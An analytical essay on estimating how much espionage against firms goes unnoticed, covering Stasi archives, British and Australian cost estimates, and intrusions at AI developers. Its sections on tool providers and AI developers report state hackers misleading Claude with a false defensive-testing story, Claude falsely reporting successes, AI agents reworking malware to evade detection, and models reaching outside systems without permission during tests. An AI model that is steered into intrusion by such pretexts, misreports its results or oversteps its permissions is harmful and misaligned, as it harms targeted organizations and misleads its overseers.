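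The East German files are a rare case in which a large part of an intelligence service's records survived its collapse. The foreign intelligence branch of the Ministry for State Security (HVA) received permission to dissolve itself in 1990 and destroyed most of its paper files. But the CIA had obtained microfilm copies of the HVA's card index, and Germany received copies of the relevant cards by 2003. Archivists also decoded surviving tapes from the HVA's database in 1998. The tapes list items of information the service received, with a registration number for each source.

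The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs used such records to estimate that about 1,500 West Germans were working for the HVA at the end of 1988. The number of agents doesn't show how many companies were spied on or how many secrets were stolen, because one engineer could deliver hundreds of documents from a single employer, and two agents could copy the same blueprint. The card index also needs careful reading, because it includes many people who were never agents, such as relatives, contacts and people who merely interested the service.

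If we knew how many of the 1,500 agents West German counterintelligence had already identified, we could divide that number by 1,500 to get a detection rate. Convictions before 1990 are a poor substitute because they leave out agents whom the authorities were watching or had turned into double agents, and they include people who had stopped spying before 1988. To find the number, researchers would have to match the counterintelligence service's list of suspects at the end of 1988 with the surviving cards, name by name.

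These records were selected differently from those on a leaked server. Officers chose which paper to destroy, but the index and the database covered successful agents as well as those who were caught, so the files don't depend on anyone in the West having noticed the spying. Their main weakness is age. An agent photographing drawings in a West German factory in 1985 left quite different traces from an intruder copying files over a network today, so a Cold War detection rate would not apply to modern intrusions.

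### What the provider of a tool can see

Spies who use a commercial service may leave a record with the company that runs it. In mid-September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic noticed a group using its Claude model to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose the targets and told the model they worked for security companies carrying out defensive tests. The model then searched for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

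The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had broken into only a handful. A survey asking all 30 whether a foreign state had broken into their networks should therefore get mostly "no" answers, and those answers would be correct. Researchers who treated every target as a victim would wrongly conclude that most victims fail to notice.

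Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This made Anthropic's record unusually complete, because the commands passed through its systems instead of staying on the attackers' computers. But the record also contained some false reports of success from Claude, such as passwords that did not work or public information presented as an important discovery, so Anthropic had to check the results before counting an intrusion.

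Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case that looks more like economic espionage. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly connected with Ukraine. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed the system's parts list and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product.

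Here the provider could see what victims usually can't, because the thieves used Claude to analyse the stolen files.

The same group used AI to check whether security products recognized its malicious software. When one did, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. If other services adopt this method, victims will probably notice a smaller share of intrusions, and awareness rates measured in earlier years will be too high for new intrusions.

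Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and it chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable or new. It found both campaigns because something about them triggered an investigation. An intelligence service that runs an openly available model on its own computers leaves the developer no record of that use. Anthropic notified the affected organizations "as appropriate" or shared intelligence with authorities and industry, but it has not published how many victims already knew.

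### Checking firms against a list

With a list of victims from an attacker's server or an intelligence agency, researchers could run a reverse record check that also tests whether victims noticed the crime, which the San Jose test could not do. They would have to leave out any victims the agency learned about from the victims' own reports.

In the earlier example of 1,000 intrusions, victims noticed 100 and reported 30 to the police. Suppose an intelligence agency independently observes 200 of the 1,000, and is equally likely to see an intrusion whether or not the victim noticed it. Victims will then have noticed about 20 of those 200. The police and the agency together would know of about 224 intrusions, counting only once the six or so that both have on record. That is more than twice the 100 that a perfect victim survey would find, so subtracting official records from survey results would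 give a negative dark figure.

An agent now visits each of the 200 victims and asks whether it already knew. Twenty can show that they did:

awareness rate = 20 / 200 = 10%

If a survey taken before the visits found 100 intrusions, dividing by 10% gives the correct total of 1,000. With only 200 victims on the list, the 95% confidence interval for the awareness rate runs from about 6% to 15%, so the estimated total runs from about 670 to 1,600. This range is still far narrower than any that could be estimated from a survey of firms alone.

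The result depends heavily on how intrusions get onto the list. If the agency were three times as likely to see an intrusion the victim had noticed as one the victim had missed, perhaps because both tend to catch clumsy intruders, 25% of the victims on its list would already have known. The estimated total would be only 400. Questioning more victims would not reveal this error, because they would come from the same biased list.

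The timing of the question also matters, because once the agent has told a firm about the intrusion, a later survey can test only whether the firm is willing to admit it, which is also worth measuring. If 100 of the 200 firms mentioned the intrusion in an ordinary survey a year later, the share of known intrusions that firms admit would be 50%. Without the agent's visit, firms would know of about 10% of intrusions and admit half of those, so a survey's sensitivity, the share of all intrusions it picks up, would be about 10% × 50%, or 5%.

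Researchers could also interview firms before anyone told them of the intrusion, but that would leave the intruder in the network while the researchers arranged interviews. A survey that the firms had already answered would be better. If a leaked list named 50 German companies, for example, a statistics office could look up what any of them had said in a panel survey before the leak, and publish only the totals. Few of the 50 would be in any one panel, so the office would probably need to combine several lists.

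The easiest method would be to add one question to every official notification, asking whether the victim had already noticed the intrusion and what evidence it had from the time. The FBI sends thousands of notifications and could collect a large sample quickly. The main fields in Cyber Guardian listed by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General include the date of the notification and the agency that identified the victim, but none records this information. The same question could reach many companies in Germany, where half the firms in Bitkom's 2026 survey that knew anything about their attackers had information from the authorities.

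No published study appears to have done a reverse record check of espionage against firms. The closest attempt is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, completed in 2014. The Transportation Command moves American troops and supplies, largely with private airlines and shipping companies. The committee wanted to know how many intrusions into these contractors the command had heard about.

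The committee gave the FBI a list of 79 contractors. Between June 2012 and May 2013 the FBI had notified 16 of them about a total of 20 intrusions or other events. It linked 15 of the events to skilled attackers of the kind often associated with governments, and attributed all 15 to China. At least nine of those were successful intrusions, and the command knew about only one of the nine.

The committee also asked 11 contractors directly about the first half of 2013. Eight said they knew of no intrusions, and the other three reported 32 between them, including one from that August. The FBI had notified only 20% of the 79 contractors in a whole year, so most of the 11 would probably have had nothing to report even if they had noticed every intrusion. The eight answers therefore don't show that companies fail to notice spies. To test their awareness, the committee would have had to compare the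 names of the eight with the FBI's list for the same months, and its report contains no such comparison.

The inquiry did compare some names. Nine of the 79 contractors belonged to a Pentagon programme in which companies voluntarily report intrusions, and six of these had reported successful ones. All six were also among the 16 that the FBI had notified. With the overlapping-lists method used for Dutch ransomware, this would imply

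16 × 6 / 6 = 16

victims among the 79 contractors, and therefore that the FBI had missed none. That conclusion would be far too optimistic. A company may report an intrusion to the Pentagon because the FBI has just told it about one, and companies that cooperate with one agency are probably easier for the other to reach.

Even the overlap among the six is uncertain, because the Pentagon centre could not determine whether the incidents they reported were the same ones the FBI knew about. A company could appear on both lists after noticing a clumsy intruder in October and missing a more skilled one in March. A proper check would have to match intrusions as well as company names, and record what each company knew before the FBI contacted it.

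## National estimates of espionage, 2011 to today

Governments have published national totals for the cost of espionage without first measuring how often victims notice it. A British estimate from 2011 used an assumed rate of theft to account for unnoticed cases. An Australian estimate from 2025 mostly covered espionage that firms had noticed, and came with a warning that the true figure was higher.

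### Britain and the United States in 2011

In February 2011 the security company Detica, working with the British Cabinet Office, estimated that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year. Detica's *The Cost of Cyber Crime* attributed £9.2 billion of this to the theft of intellectual property (IP), such as designs and trade secrets, and £7.6 billion to industrial espionage, mainly the theft of information about tenders and mergers. Both categories could include theft by foreign intelligence services as well as by rivals.

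For IP, Detica multiplied four numbers for each industry:

loss = value of the IP × share stolen × share thieves can exploit × share of revenue lost

Suppose an industry's IP is worth £1 billion a year, thieves can exploit half of what they steal, and the owner loses 20% of the revenue from the exploited half. The loss is £5 million if they steal 5% of the IP and £50 million if they steal 50%.

Detica had no data on the share stolen, which it admitted "cannot at present be measured with any degree of confidence". It assumed that theft rises in proportion to the thieves' motivation, which it judged from factors such as the size of the market and the value of reaching it first. The £27 billion comes from a "most likely" case, between a best case in which thieves take very little and a worst case in which they take most of the IP worth stealing.

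Light Blue Touchpaper's *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011) objected that Detica never published the probabilities of theft it used, so outsiders could not check the total or see how far apart the three cases were. Detica had described its results as an illustrative guide, not a robust estimate. The government has since added a note to the Cabinet Office's *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011) that refers readers to a review with a more recent assessment.

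Detica's method allows for unnoticed theft because it starts with everything a thief could take, but the amount that goes unnoticed is a guess.

In October 2011 the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive told Congress that academic estimates of America's annual loss from economic espionage ran from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, a range it called so wide "as to be meaningless". The top figure is about what the whole country spent on research and development in 2008 ($398 billion). Successful research is worth more than it costs, so a loss that large is possible, but it is hard to believe.

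The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what a stolen secret is worth. An executive told the office that his company based the value on what it had spent on salaries, supplies and similar costs. American civil courts instead use the profits or royalties that the owner can no longer earn. If a formula cost $20 million to develop and would have earned $200 million, its theft could add either amount to a national total.

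Segal added in *The Scope of the Problem* that the security firms behind many of the surveys benefit when hacking looks widespread and serious. Detica acknowledged that it, too, sold protection against cyberattacks.

### What the A$12.5 billion contains

In July 2025, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic security service, released a report it had commissioned from the Australian Institute of Criminology. *The cost of espionage* estimates that espionage by or for foreign states cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year. The institute adapted a method it had used to estimate the costs of organized crime. The estimate excludes spying between private companies.

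The itemized losses, in millions of Australian dollars, make up less than a third of that total:

| Direct cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents at medium and large businesses | 761.6 | 1,193.8 |
| Cyber incidents at public universities | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Insiders at businesses | 266.6 | 324.8 |
| Insiders at public universities | not given | 25.0 |
| Online theft of IP from businesses | 1,247.8 | 1,901.0 |
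| IP theft from government, non-profits and universities | 413.0 | 628.0 |
| Sum | about 2,700 | 4,087.1 |

Even with the high figures, the institute left A$8.4 billion unitemized because it had calculated many of the costs from classified data. That amount covers cyber incidents at federal agencies and everything that governments, businesses and universities spent on preventing and responding to espionage.

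Spending on prevention is a real cost, but it is a poor measure of how much spying takes place. If Australia doubled its counter-espionage budget and the number of spies stayed the same, this part of the "cost of espionage" would rise. Much of the spending also protects against other threats, such as ordinary cybercrime, and the institute relied on experts' judgment to decide what share to count as a cost of espionage.

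### The business chain

The figure for cyber incidents at businesses is the easiest to trace. It multiplies five numbers:

cost = businesses × incident rate × espionage share × share harmed × cost per case

The incident rate comes from an Australian Bureau of Statistics survey, in which 22.1% of businesses reported a cyber security incident in the year to June 2022. The researchers excluded every business that had reported scams or fraud, the most common type of incident, to avoid counting the same business twice. That left 5.7% of businesses, which had reported incidents such as unauthorized access, malicious software or a defaced website.

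They adjusted this rate for industry and size, which gave 16.1% for medium-sized mining businesses (20 to 199 employees) and 21.5% for larger ones. They left small businesses out of the cost estimate, partly because few of the espionage cases they had reviewed involved one.

They took the espionage share from an annual report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which attributed 17% of confirmed data breaches worldwide to state-sponsored espionage. They preferred this report because it gave figures for separate industries, such as 55% for mining and 20% for manufacturing, and they asked experts to check how they had matched these to Australian industries. They were also reassured by Bitkom's 2024 survey of German companies, in which 20% of victims blamed foreign intelligence services. The two figures were close partly by chance, since Bitkom's changes so much from year to year.

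The researchers also used the Bureau's survey to estimate the share of affected businesses that suffered any harm. They took the cost per case from Bitkom for medium-sized businesses (A$969,875) and from IBM for large ones (A$4.6 million). Both figures exclude the value of stolen IP, which the researchers counted separately. They rejected Australian government averages because those included scams and relied on victims' own reports, with little detail about what the costs covered. Bitkom's figures also come from victims' reports, but they are broken down by component.

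For 1,000 medium-sized mining companies, the chain runs as follows, if half of the victims suffer harm:

1,000 × 0.161 × 0.55 × 0.5 × A$969,875 = A$43 million

The published range of A$761.6 million to A$1,193.8 million captures only part of the uncertainty, because only one of the five numbers behind it, the espionage share, varies. The low share is 90% of the medium share in every industry where the medium share is above zero. The high share is about 35% above the medium share because it includes state-sponsored breaches carried out for money. It also assigns a small share to two industries where the medium share is zero. The incident rate, the share harmed and the cost per case stay fixed. If the true cost per case could be anywhere from half to double the assumed cost, the range would run from about A$380 million to A$2.4 billion.

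For universities, the researchers started with a British survey because it covered higher education. They estimated that 13 Australian public universities had suffered a compromise, then applied Verizon's share for education. The result, up to A$14.5 million, represents about three incidents.

### Insiders and stolen research

The insider chain depends even more on judgment. The researchers started with an industry figure that 83% of businesses had experienced an insider threat, which includes careless employees. In a second industry study, 26% of the affected organizations said that the insider had acted with criminal or malicious intent. Together these give 21.6% of businesses. Experts then suggested that 2% of such cases involved espionage:

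0.83 × 0.26 × 0.02 = 0.43% of medium and large businesses

Multiplying this by an average cost per malicious insider gives the high estimate of A$324.8 million. The institute does not explain how the experts arrived at 2%, and a figure of 4% would have doubled the estimate.

The low estimate of A$266.6 million uses only the cases that intelligence agencies had heard about in 2023–24, while the high one is supposed to include unreported cases. If the average cost is the same in both, the agencies knew about 82% of all cases, a higher reporting rate than for car theft in the United States. That is very hard to reconcile with the institute's statement that detected espionage is only a small fraction of the total. The experts may have had the reported cases in mind when they chose 2%, in which case the two estimates are not independent.

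Theft of IP from businesses is the largest item. The researchers estimated how many businesses had lost IP online and applied the same espionage shares. They used a study that found businesses with IP rights were 1.6 times as profitable as others, and assumed that theft reversed this advantage. This presumably means a 37.5% loss of profit (1 − 1/1.6). The assumption is strong, because profitable firms may register more IP, and a company still holds its patents and trademarks after someone copies its design.

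Mining accounts for more than 70% of this item. The institute points to the industry's vulnerability, and cites a company that allegedly lost A$1.43 billion after a cyber operation in 2008 gave buyers an advantage in price negotiations. But mining's total is also high because the method multiplies the industry's large profits by a large espionage share. If a fall in ore prices halved mining profits, the estimate of IP theft would drop by more than a third even if thieves took the same files.

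The researchers found no credible estimate of how much research is stolen from universities, government bodies and non-profits. They instead used the share of articles submitted to academic journals that contain plagiarism, which they set at 2.5%. The resulting figure of up to A$628.0 million is probably the weakest in the table, because plagiarism has little in common with stealing data for a foreign state.

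### Why the count is a floor

Nearly every estimate of how common the crimes are starts with cases that someone noticed. Businesses told the Bureau of Statistics about incidents and losses they knew of, Verizon counted confirmed breaches, and companies in the insider studies described employees they had caught. The plagiarism rate also comes from journal editors' reports of what they had found. Only the 2% figure for insiders might allow for unnoticed cases, but it was calculated by multiplying a rate of known cases.

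No later step adds the intrusions that businesses never noticed. The result is therefore a minimum estimate of the number of cases, provided the cases counted as espionage really were espionage.

The espionage share has a less obvious bias. Verizon's 17% is a share of detected breaches, and spies are probably harder to detect than other intruders. Suppose that someone detects 10% of espionage breaches and 80% of all others. Out of 100 detected breaches, 17 are espionage and 83 are not, so the numbers that occurred are

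espionage: 17 / 0.10 = 170

other breaches: 83 / 0.80 = 104

Espionage would then make up 170 of 274 breaches, or 62%, although it is 17% of detected breaches. The table keeps the detection rate for other breaches at 80% and varies the rate for espionage.

| Detection rate for espionage | Espionage breaches behind 17 detected ones | True share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 | 17% |
| 40% | 43 | 29% |
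| 20% | 85 | 45% |
| 10% | 170 | 62% |
| 5% | 340 | 77% |

The observed 17% equals the true share only if espionage is as easy to detect as other breaches, which nobody believes.

Replacing 17% with 62% in the Australian chain would multiply the number of espionage cases by only 3.65, but the true number in this example is ten times the detected one. The incident rate is also too low by a factor of 2.74, because there are 274 real breaches for every 100 detected. Correcting both numbers gives the full tenfold increase (3.65 × 2.74 = 10).

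Multiplying the cost by ten would also be wrong. In this chain, the cost per case comes mostly from investigating the incident, rebuilding systems, paying lawyers and losing customers' trust. A company that never discovers the intruder bears almost none of these costs. It may still lose sales to whoever received its designs, but that loss belongs under IP theft, where the assumptions are weaker. A tenfold undercount of cases could therefore mean a much smaller error in the estimate of incident costs and a very large one in the estimate of IP theft.

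### Errors that push the estimate up

Wrongly attributing criminal breaches to espionage would make the espionage share too high. If criminals committed five of the 17 breaches, only 12 detected cases would be espionage. At the same detection rates, the number of espionage breaches that occurred would fall from 170 to 120, and their true share from 62% to 52%.

The researchers also applied Verizon's share to a much broader set of events. Verizon's figure covers breaches in which data reached an unauthorized person. The Bureau's survey counted infected computers, attacks that overload a website, and impersonation by email. Espionage is probably less common among these events, so Verizon's share is likely too high for them.

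The cost figures may be too high as well. Averages from loss surveys can depend on a few very large answers. Australian firms with 20 employees may also lose less than the German firms that answered Bitkom's survey.

Other choices lower the estimate. The researchers assumed only one insider case per business and dropped any business that had suffered both a scam and an intrusion. They also used worldwide figures for each industry, although Verizon attributed 34% of breaches in the Asia-Pacific region to espionage, twice the worldwide share. Using the regional figure could roughly double the result, though it may not be more accurate for Australia because the region is large and varied.

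The institute's claim that its estimates are too low is convincing for the number of cases. It is much less convincing for the cost, because some errors raise that estimate, others lower it, and nobody has measured them. The calculation is less certain than "at least A$12.5 billion" suggests.

### The critics

Higginbottom (2025), in *ASIO's $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn't add up*, objected that ASIO had paid for the research, supplied much of the evidence, and then used the result to justify its budget. The institute acknowledges ASIO's funding and help, but readers can't check the classified part, which is most of the total. Higginbottom also found it odd to call an estimate conservative while quoting figures of "up to" a certain amount. That point is fair but limited, because if the total includes the high figures, switching to the low ones would reduce it by at most about A$1.4 billion.

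Some of Higginbottom's other criticisms are mistaken. The institute names Verizon as its source for separating state espionage from ordinary cybercrime and prints the share for each industry, though he wrote that it does not explain how it separated them. It also describes estimating how much of the cost of multipurpose security measures was due to espionage, though he said it included the full cost.

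His criticism of the "prevented costs", which are not part of the A$12.5 billion, is stronger. The institute suggests that counter-espionage may have saved Australia tens of billions more, based on scenarios such as a week-long digital disruption costing A$5.9 billion. The Strategist's *Espionage costs Australia more than $12.5 billion a year*, which praised the study as sophisticated, treated these sums as what Australia risks if its defences fail. But the saving depends on how much the defences reduce the chance of each event, which the institute does not give. Lowering the annual chance of the week-long disruption by one percentage point would save an average of A$59 million a year, while lowering it by ten points would save A$593 million.

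Austin (2026), a cyber policy specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, found no convincing method or compelling case study in the report and thought the insider estimate was poorly grounded. He suggested grading incidents by seriousness to separate those that deserve ASIO's attention from those a company could handle with the police. He also asked whether commercial espionage should be a lower priority for ASIO than political violence.

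Austin described the A$12.5 billion as the cost of mitigation and counter-espionage alone, but it also includes the direct losses. He put business losses of A$2.8 billion at just over 0.001% of Australia's economic output of A$2.7 trillion, but the correct figure is about 0.1%. That share is still small, but it can't settle the question of priorities because it leaves out most undetected losses, as well as military and political secrets, which Austin considers the more serious loss.

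### Known cases and ASIO's disruptions

The institute states that it assumed the known cases of recent years reflect the general pattern of espionage against Australia. This is a stronger assumption than Quetelet's, that known crime is a constant fraction of all crime, because it requires the known fraction to be about the same for every kind of target and method, as well as from year to year. The researchers made this assumption after consulting experts, because they had little other information.

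The assumption can mislead. The researchers left out small businesses because they had few known cases there and concluded that states were less likely to target them. But small firms also tend to monitor their networks less, so spies may be stealing from them unnoticed.

ASIO also publishes its own count of "major disruptions" of espionage and foreign interference (covert meddling in the country's affairs). It reported 12 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. That was more than in the previous eight years combined, so the yearly average had at least quadrupled.

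That rise could reflect more spying, more spy-catching or both. Part of it may come from Australia's Counter Foreign Interference Taskforce, which was set up in mid-2020 and had carried out more than 120 operations by 2024. ASIO also decides when to disrupt an operation instead of continuing to watch it, and which disruptions count as major.

More recent figures suggest that the count has stopped rising. *'Spying at unprecedented levels'* (Dziedzic, 2025) reports that ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, spoke in July 2025 of 24 major disruptions in three years. The acting head gave parliament the same number that December (Noyes, 2025, *Senate Estimates opening statement*). If 11 of the 24 took place in 2023, the other two years had 13 between them, or six or seven a year. The comparison is rough because ASIO did not give exact dates.

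Espionage is unlikely to have fallen by 40% after 2023. Burgess still described it as at "extreme levels" in June 2026, in a speech reproduced in Gunaratna's *The changing Australian threat landscape* (2026). He also said that ASIO had increased its counter-terrorism resources in 2024 and that they had continued to grow. If ASIO moved some of its officers from counter-espionage to this work, disruptions could fall while spying increased. The earlier rise in disruptions could also reflect a change in resources, so neither change is good evidence of a trend in espionage.

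If ASIO judged the cases correctly, at least 24 serious operations took place. The count would be more informative if ASIO also published how many officers worked on such cases each year, how it first learned of each case, and whether the target had already noticed the operation.

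## Applying the methods to AI developers, 2023 to today

AI developers are an obvious target for espionage, since a rival who obtains their research or a trained model can avoid much of the cost of producing it. Only a handful of cases are public. The table lists the main ones in which someone gained access to a developer's secrets or systems, or allegedly tried to.

| Case | Who discovered it | Time until discovery | Became public | State involved |
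|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into OpenAI's messaging systems, 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | July 2024 | OpenAI thought not |
| Copying of Google's AI files by an engineer, from May 2022 | Google | Up to 19 months | March 2024 | A jury thought so, but the judge found too little evidence |
| Malicious code in OpenAI's app-signing process, March 2026 | Not disclosed | At most 10 days | April 2026 | North Korea, according to Google |
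| Recorder in an OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | OpenAI staff | About 2 days | October 2026 | Suspected, not proved |
| Entry into Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Anthropic noticed part of it, and the intruders reported it | Not disclosed | October 2026 | No |

### Five public cases

In 2023, a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the company's internal messaging systems. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI, and did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), executives told the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The New York Times broke the story about 15 months after the staff heard it. Police records would have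 missed this theft, but a survey in mid-2023 would have counted it if OpenAI had answered honestly. Because OpenAI did not call the FBI, it probably based its view that no state was involved only on what its own staff could see.

The Google engineer, Linwei Ding, removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to court records described in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Ding was still working at Google in December 2023, so the company presumably did not know about the theft for most of that time. Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

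In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. According to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding intended to give anyone in the government trade secrets. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Ding has appealed.

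A count of convictions for economic espionage at AI developers would have included Ding in the spring of 2026 but not in the autumn, although the facts about what Ding copied had not changed. The ruling means only that prosecutors could not prove Ding's knowledge or intent beyond reasonable doubt, and a state may still have stood to gain. A statistician could accept weaker evidence than a court, but would then count more false cases.

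The clearest state-linked intrusion of 2026 began on 31 March, when attackers put malicious code into Axios, a library that many software developers use. OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the process it uses to certify its Mac apps as genuine had downloaded and run the malicious version. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI did not disclose who alerted it, but outsiders had widely reported the Axios attack, so this may well have been external notification. Nobody has shown that the attackers were after OpenAI's secrets or even knew their code had run there.

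The recorder is the only case in the table with published dates for both the act and its discovery. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone plugged it into the back of a conference-room television on about 28 September, and staff found it on about 30 September. Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and announced the arrest four days later. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations, a charge that doesn't require a link to a foreign state. According to a defence motion described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over. Staff found this device in about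 two days, but that doesn't show whether they have missed others.

AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). They got in through other companies' software, after failing for several days to break into Anthropic's own. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

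This resembles a staged test. The word "some" matters because, if Cathedral had been a foreign service, Anthropic might have known about an intrusion without knowing how far it went. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did. If that is true, even Cathedral's own account is an incomplete list of what a perfect defender would have noticed.

### Disputed cases

A survey that asks about "state intrusions" would also have to decide whether to count cases in which nobody broke into a network. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the restrictions. If the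 suspicion was correct and nobody else had told Anthropic, the company would have answered "no" to a survey in good faith.

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a probability of about 20% that a China-linked group had obtained meaningful access. It was nearly certain that SK Telecom, a South Korean company, had access through an Anthropic programme, but found it highly questionable that SK Telecom counted as a China-linked group. Most of its doubt was about this classification, which more information about who logged in would not settle.

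The choice of definition matters even more for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, three US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. But a company that acts with its government's awareness is not necessarily stealing for the state, so distillation may not count as espionage. A developer can count suspicious queries in its own logs, so it may notice distillation much more often than a quiet intrusion. If a survey counted distillation, several of the largest American developers would probably answer "yes", and the result would be of little use for estimating how many have spies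 in their networks.

### Why AI developers are hard to survey

Perhaps 20 companies in the world develop models that a foreign intelligence service would go to much trouble to steal. A statistics office can survey all of them, but it can't make the sample larger or easily keep the answers anonymous. If a report states that one of 20 developers found a foreign service in its network, journalists will try to identify the company, and may need only a hint about its size or country.

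Survey researchers sometimes protect respondents with a coin toss. Each firm tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and truthfully answers whether it has been a victim if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal that a particular firm was a victim. The estimated share of victims is then twice the share of "yes" answers, minus 1. This works with thousands of respondents, but with 20 firms and no victims, chance alone would usually produce between 6 and 14 "yes" answers, giving estimates from −40% to +40%.

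The firms also differ greatly in what they have to steal. A company with one of the three or four best models may attract several intelligence services at once, while a smaller one that gives its models away attracts none. An average across the firms would be inaccurate for both kinds, and the survey is of little use if the top few companies refuse to take part.

Lawyers will often advise AI developers to refuse to answer a survey about breaches. A written admission could become evidence in a lawsuit by shareholders or customers. A US-listed company that judged a breach too minor to disclose to investors would not want to describe it as serious in a survey. If the company learned of the intrusion from an intelligence agency, the details may be classified.

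Even a firm willing to answer a questionnaire may answer it incorrectly, because few people there know about any given incident. In 2026, OpenAI models communicated with outside systems without permission during a test. According to Representative Casar's office, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had observed this as early as late May, but nobody communicated its significance. An executive answering a questionnaire in June could honestly have reported nothing unusual.

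Members of Congress have come closest to surveying the industry. In April 2026 Senator Banks's office (2026) published a letter asking AI companies how they vet staff and detect insider threats, and whether they believe they can secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Answers to the last question would measure firms' confidence, which may well be highest at those that notice least. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at the security firm Irregular, had seen anomalous activity during its own tests before 23 July, which is closer to a question about awareness. In a second letter, he complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this question. If firms won't answer a congressman publicly, a statistician would need to offer them much better confidentiality to get answers.

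### Twenty firms that report nothing

Suppose a survey overcomes all this, and 20 AI developers truthfully answer that they know of no state intrusion in the past year. Let p be the chance that a firm knows of one. If every firm has the same p and the firms' risks are independent, the chance that all 20 answer "no" is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

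(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

So at most 13.9% of firms like these know of a state intrusion. The researcher divides this figure by the awareness rate (the chance that a firm with an intrusion knows about it) to get an upper limit on the share of firms that had one.

| Awareness rate | 95% upper limit on firms with a state intrusion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
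| 10% | none |

If a penetrated firm has a 10% chance of knowing, the division gives 139%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Even if all 20 firms had a foreign service in their networks, there would be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of them knew, so twenty "no" answers would be unremarkable.

A larger survey could compensate for low awareness, but this industry has too few developers for that. At an awareness rate of 10%, the survey would need 29 "no" answers to bring the upper limit below 100%, and 59 to bring it below 50%.

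Little evidence shows which row of the table is right. The Pentagon's staged tests in the 1990s found an awareness rate of 4%, which would also give no limit. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems by mistake during tests. Two said they had not detected the activity, and Anthropic had yet to hear from the third, according to Fortune (2026). With two misses out of two, the same calculation allows an awareness rate of up to 78%.

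The awareness rate for firms can also be higher than the rate for single intrusions. If a firm suffers five intrusions and has an independent 10% chance of noticing each, it has a 41% chance of knowing about at least one. There would then be a limit of 34%, rather than no limit. But the five chances are unlikely to be independent, since a firm that misses one intruder probably still has the same security gap when the next one arrives.

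If firms face unequal but independent risks, 13.9% is still a valid upper limit on the average chance that a firm knows of an intrusion, but that average isn't very informative. If spies care about only five of the 20 firms, the other 15 answers add nothing, and the limit for those five is 45%. Correcting for an awareness rate of 50% raises it to 90%.

Dependence between firms is a more serious problem. AI developers use many of the same suppliers, so one campaign can reach several of them. Axios is one example, and Mercor, a contractor that handles data for several developers, is another. Tom's Hardware traces unauthorized access to Mythos to a breach at Mercor, which resulted from a breach at another software supplier. In the extreme case, one campaign enters either all 20 firms or none, and either all of them notice or none do. Their answers then contain no more information than a single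 answer, and the limit on p would be 95%.

OpenAI could truthfully answer either "yes" or "no" about Axios, depending on whether a state-linked group's code in an automated process counts as an intrusion. One "yes" among the 20 would raise the limit on p from 13.9% to 21.6%. At an awareness rate of 50%, the limit would rise from 28% to 43%.

### A linked survey

The calculation needs an awareness rate measured among AI developers themselves. A trusted body could estimate this rate by confidentially linking the firms' answers, the government's notifications to victims, and the results of staged tests.

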